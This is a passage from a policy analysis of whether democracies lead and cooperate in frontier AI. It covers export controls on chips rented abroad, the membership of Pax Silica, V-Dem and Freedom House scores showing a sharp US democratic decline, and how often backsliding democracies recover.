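Forethought would not give every country a vote. The US government would be unlikely to accept that, and Forethought fears it could make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64 percent of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 percent did, which is still worrying for a coalition that is supposed to stay democratic without outside pressure.

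Forethought also argues that replacing one ruler with 100 million represented people increases representation by a factor of 100 million, and that extending it from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about another factor of ten. This is a reasonable way to measure how many moral views influence the future, but a poor way to measure whether people have a say, because billions would have none if representation stopped at hundreds of millions.

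Excluded states would get large benefits and "credible reassurances" about their sovereignty. Forethought wants these partly so that those states don't steal the models or attack the project. Once the project had a decisive advantage, though, little except its goodwill would make its promises credible. The same problem affects Forethought's proposal that members adopt temporary rules and renegotiate them after some years, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Members who benefited from the temporary rules could use a superintelligence to help keep them in place, which Intelsat's members could not do.

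### Scenarios sorted by speed and openness

Some scenario writers start with how AI develops rather than which country leads. In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues published five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, which lists the main uncertainties and combines their possible values into consistent futures. In one scenario, AI stops improving much, a possibility that the race scenarios leave out.

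The Centre for Future Generations imagines a plateau in AI progress, with two endings set in 2029. Companies have used up the good data on the internet, artificial data is costly and ineffective, and AI agents still struggle with long tasks. In "A bright winter", slower and decentralised AI brings trust, resilience and wide access. In "Decentralised mayhem", open systems spread out of control, cyberattacks multiply, and a backlash reshapes the digital world. AI has moved far beyond that plateau since 2025, so the scenarios are more useful for their politics than as forecasts.

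The two endings differ in whether societies cope with AI that nobody controls centrally. A lead would be worth little in either, whether a democracy or an autocracy held it, because so many people would have similar systems. Regime type could still matter, since a democracy and an autocracy would probably respond to "Decentralised mayhem" differently. A frightened electorate might accept identity checks, monitoring and software licences that it would reject in calmer times, and a government with authoritarian ambitions would have a popular reason to impose them.

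## How the coalition of 2026 compares with the premise

Every plan to keep or share a democratic lead in AI assumes that the lead exists. Claim 1, that developers in democracies hold the frontier, is true in December 2026 because the strongest publicly released models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the lead is a matter of months, and it depends almost entirely on the United States.

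Epoch AI found that Chinese models reached the same test scores as American models an average of seven months later. This is still a useful measure of the gap, but it can include only models that outsiders can test. If an American company keeps its best model for its own staff for half a year, the true gap is wider than the measured one. A Chinese laboratory could also hold a model back, but a company that is behind has more reason to release what it has.

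Compute is more lopsided. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for Europe, Japan, the Gulf and everyone else. If the United States stopped being a democracy, the remaining democracies would have less compute than China, and claim 1 would probably be false even though no chips or models had moved.

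### The rule on rented chips

National shares of compute also don't show who is using the chips. A Chinese laboratory can rent a data centre in Malaysia, which is one of the loopholes Anthropic wanted closed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, closed much of this loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total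 processing performance, the measure of chip speed that American export rules use. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run needs.

The threshold applies to each data centre, or to each group of centres that work as a single unit. A Chinese company could presumably stay under it by renting a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected providers. That would be enough to serve customers or run small experiments, but not to train one very large model.

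The rule is too new to have affected any measurement of the gap. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January. The rule's effect will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants. It addresses one of the two workarounds that Anthropic blamed for how small China's deficit is, but not the other, distillation, which doesn't require rented chips.

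### Who belongs to the coalition

Claim 2, that the democracies act as a coalition, is harder to check because several groupings overlap. The closest thing to a formal coalition is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India in February.

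The Gulf monarchies are also starting to host American AI. The Emirati company G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI is a partner in the first gigawatt. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. According to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), the UAE bans political parties, and all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers.

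The table gives each country's 2025 score on the Liberal Democracy Index, taken from Nord and colleagues. The index runs from 0 to 1 and covers 179 countries.

| Country | Part in American-led AI | Score | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Makes the most advanced chipmaking machines | 0.77 | 18 |
| South Korea | Makes most of the fast memory for AI chips | 0.74 | 22 |
| Japan | Supplies chipmaking machines and materials | 0.73 | 24 |
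| Taiwan | Manufactures most advanced AI chips | 0.70 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | Early signatory of Pax Silica | 0.69 | 30 |
| United States | Designs the chips and trains the leading models | 0.57 | 51 |
| Singapore | Early signatory of Pax Silica | 0.36 | 87 |
| India | Joined Pax Silica in February 2026 | 0.26 | 105 |
| Qatar | Joined Pax Silica in January 2026 | 0.09 | 151 |
| United Arab Emirates | Joined Pax Silica and hosts a large campus | 0.08 | 155 |
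| Saudi Arabia | Buys chips for its own data centres | 0.05 | 167 |
| China | The main rival | 0.04 | 171 |

The countries that make the chips are all democracies, and the other four all score higher than the United States. A coalition of democracies therefore does exist in the part of the industry where it has the most leverage over China. Those countries are in it because they spent decades building industries that are very hard to copy, not because anyone chose them for their politics. Where Washington chooses its partners, it picks countries with money, energy or a large market, and some of them are about as autocratic as China. The difference between the Saudi and Chinese scores is smaller than the uncertainty in either one.

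The US government's own descriptions of its policy don't mention democracy either. In its announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026) wrote that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" without endangering American national security. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, has a similar aim. Through it, the government helps groups of companies sell packages of chips, models and applications abroad. The program requires buyers to satisfy export controls but doesn't require them to be democratic.

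The licensing rules sort countries in much the same way. Besides its worldwide provisions, the November rule requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster reports that the government's reason was the risk of chips being diverted. Brazil, which scores 0.70 on the Liberal Democracy Index, well above the United States, faces the same requirement as Thailand and Indonesia, which are electoral autocracies. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, so a seller needs a licence to supply a Brazilian cloud company but may not need one to supply an American-owned company in Brazil.

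The American government asks its partners to be reliable on chips and doesn't set conditions on how they treat their own citizens. That can be sensible policy for a government that wants to stop smuggling, because a smuggler in a democracy can damage an American lead as much as one in an autocracy. But it differs from the entente strategy, in which Amodei wanted members to support democracy or, in his later version, to reject AI-powered repression.

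#### Frictions among the allies

Relations among the democracies are also poor. In 2025 the United States threatened the sovereignty of allies and withdrew from several United Nations bodies, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). Nord and colleagues report that after the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different law. Singapore joined Pax Silica and within a year was among the countries whose chip purchases need a licence.

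American export policy has changed direction often enough to make planning difficult for partners. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip access and put new controls on some model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it, including the export category for model weights, until November 2026.

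Despite all this, the Netherlands and Japan still restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, which is where the coalition matters most. But the restrictions cost their companies sales, and a government is more likely to accept that loss for an ally it trusts.

The coalition has also cut back on promoting democracy, which was the purpose of Amodei's bargain in 2024. In 2025 the United States, once the largest donor of foreign aid, closed its aid agency, cancelled about $80.5 billion in aid, and decided to stop commenting on whether foreign elections were fair. European governments have made cuts too. Freedom House reports that Britain plans to reduce its aid by 40 percent and that Germany has taken more than €3.5 billion out of its humanitarian and development budgets since 2023. If powerful AI gave these countries an overwhelming advantage next year, they would have fewer people and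 programmes to help other countries become democratic than they had in 2024.

### How the leading democracies score

Claim 3 is that the leading democracies stay democracies. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index between 2024 and 2025, and from 20th place to 51st. V-Dem's release statement calls this by far the largest one-year drop in the country since 1789. The dataset has 25,464 yearly scores, covering every country since 1789, and only 36 of them show a larger drop from the previous year. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

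Most of the decline is in limits on the president. The score for how far Congress constrains the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues cite the president's cancellation of spending Congress had approved, his dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies, and the 225 executive orders he signed in a year when Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The score for freedom of expression also fell sharply, from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73.

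Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 100, reports a much smaller change. It lowered the United States' score by three points to 81, citing gridlock in Congress combined with a more assertive president, pressure on free speech, and weaker safeguards against corruption. The country is still in the top category, Free, but it has lost 12 points since 2005, more than any other Free country except Nauru and Bulgaria. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) notes that the United States now has the same score as South Africa.

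Most of America's partners are doing better. Taiwan News (2026) reports Freedom House scores of 96 for Japan and 93 for Taiwan, and the European Union averages 90, down four points in 20 years. India scores 62 and lost its Free rating in 2020. China, by comparison, scores 9. But V-Dem added Britain in 2025 to its list of countries moving away from democracy.

The weak and strong readings of claim 3 now give different results for the United States. It comfortably meets the weak one, which requires only free elections, with a score of 0.74 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index and a likely range of 0.69 to 0.79. On V-Dem's classification it failed the strong one in 2025, but that result is less certain. One of the conditions for a liberal democracy is a score above 0.8 for rights and limits on power, and the United States has 0.75, plus or minus 0.06. A slightly different set of experts might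 have kept it classified as a liberal democracy. Freedom House has no separate category for liberal democracies, so its Free rating doesn't show whether the United States meets the strong reading.

Nord and colleagues also weight their world averages by population, territory and economic output, to show how much of each belongs to democracies. A rough compute-weighted average can be calculated from the 2024 chip shares, using the United States' and China's own scores and assuming an average of 0.5 for everyone else. It is about 0.65 with the American score for 2023 and about 0.48 with the score for 2025. The chip shares are the same in both calculations, so the drop of about a quarter comes from the decline in the American score.

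### How experts produce the scores

Someone who distrusts these numbers should look at where they come from. V-Dem sends questions to people who know a country well, and V-Dem says that typically five or more of them rate each indicator independently, often on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model combines their answers, allowing for the fact that some experts are stricter or less consistent than others. The resulting scores feed into broader indices. The Liberal Democracy Index combines the electoral index, *E*, with an index of rights and limits on power, *L*:

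Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 *E*^1.585 + 0.25 *L* + 0.5 *E*^1.585 *L*

For the United States in 2025, with *E* at 0.74 and *L* at 0.75, this gives about 0.57. The last term, which multiplies the two parts, has half of the weight, so excellent elections can't make up for a powerless legislature. If *L* fell to zero and *E* stayed the same, the score would be 0.16.

Freedom House uses a different method. According to Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts propose the ratings, expert advisers check them, and both groups agree on the final scores with the staff. Each of the 25 indicators is worth up to four points, so a marked deterioration in one area may lower a country's score by only one point. This probably explains part of the gap between the two organisations on the United States.

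#### Whether the experts are biased

V-Dem's experts may rate a government lower because they dislike it. About 77 percent of them have doctorates, and the Trump administration has been in open conflict with universities. Academics who have lost funding may find it hard to rate the rule of law calmly. Heavy news coverage of democratic decline could also lead experts to see it in events they would once have ignored.

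In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng tested for this using measures that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade and suggested that the experts' standards might have changed. Defenders of expert ratings reply that such measures miss how democracies are usually weakened today, when an elected leader takes over the courts and the press long before losing an election becomes impossible. Both points seem right, because trouble tends to show up late in facts that are easy to count, but earlier judgements are easier to get wrong.

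In a commentary printed at the back of V-Dem's 2026 report, four of the project's five principal investigators say that some of the report's conclusions about global decline are overstated. They object to averages that a few huge countries dominate and to regime categories with arbitrary boundaries. They note that the average country's score on the liberal index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. But they don't dispute the American result, which they call "the big story".

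The pattern of the American scores is also evidence that the experts weren't simply hostile to the administration. Hostile experts could have lowered every score, but freedom of association fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. The unchanged election scores aren't further evidence of this, because V-Dem rates elections only in the years when they happen, so experts gave no new election ratings in 2025. V-Dem's next report will be the first to include the midterm elections of November 2026.

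Bias might therefore have exaggerated the fall, but it's unlikely to have produced all of it. V-Dem gives a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score. Even 0.62 would be a severe drop from 0.75 and would leave the country around 42nd in the world. Public opinion is of limited help. Pew Research Center finds that roughly seven in ten Americans are dissatisfied with how their democracy is working, but some may be unhappy that the president has too much power and others that judges keep blocking him.

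### How often backsliding democracies recover

A low score in 2025 would matter less for the premise if countries usually recovered before AI became decisive. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 percent of the democratic declines in the current worldwide wave have been followed by a recovery, or "U-turn". Poland and Brazil are recent examples. Established democracies are more stable still. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout the next 20 years. That is a loss of about 0.7 percent a year, lower than the 2 percent used for illustration in earlier sections. At 0.7 percent a year, a country would have a 90 percent chance of keeping its rating for 15 years.

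Each of these figures makes the United States look slightly better than it should. A U-turn only means that democracy started to improve again, so a country can make one without returning to its earlier level, and Zambia's democracy is already declining again after its U-turn. The Freedom House rate is an average that includes many countries with no sign of trouble. Hungary and the United States both scored 93 points in 2005, and Hungary now scores 65. CFR's *Freedom House's Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide* (2026) says Freedom House is too optimistic about the long-term future of democracy.

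Newer democracies do much worse. V-Dem tracks 20 countries where democracy is now declining soon after a period of progress. Fourteen of them were democracies at some point in that cycle, and only four still are. The United States has much older institutions, so their record probably makes its prospects look worse than they are, but it is a fair warning about some of the partners a coalition might recruit.

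Recovery also takes time, and there is little of it in the AI scenarios. Nord and colleagues find that most U-turns come around the end of the first electoral cycle, which for the present administration means the presidential election of November 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and both of Anthropic's futures are set in 2028. If those dates are right, the most important decisions about AI could be made before the point when backsliding democracies usually recover.

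Countries have recovered with the help of courts and legislatures that still constrain the leader, a united opposition, independent media and sustained peaceful protest. All of these depend on people whose cooperation a government needs. South Korea is the clearest case among America's AI partners. Its president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, but legislators got inside and voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed the president in April 2025, it gave part of the credit for that vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. V-Dem listed the country as declining in 2024 and now has it close to qualifying as a democratizer.
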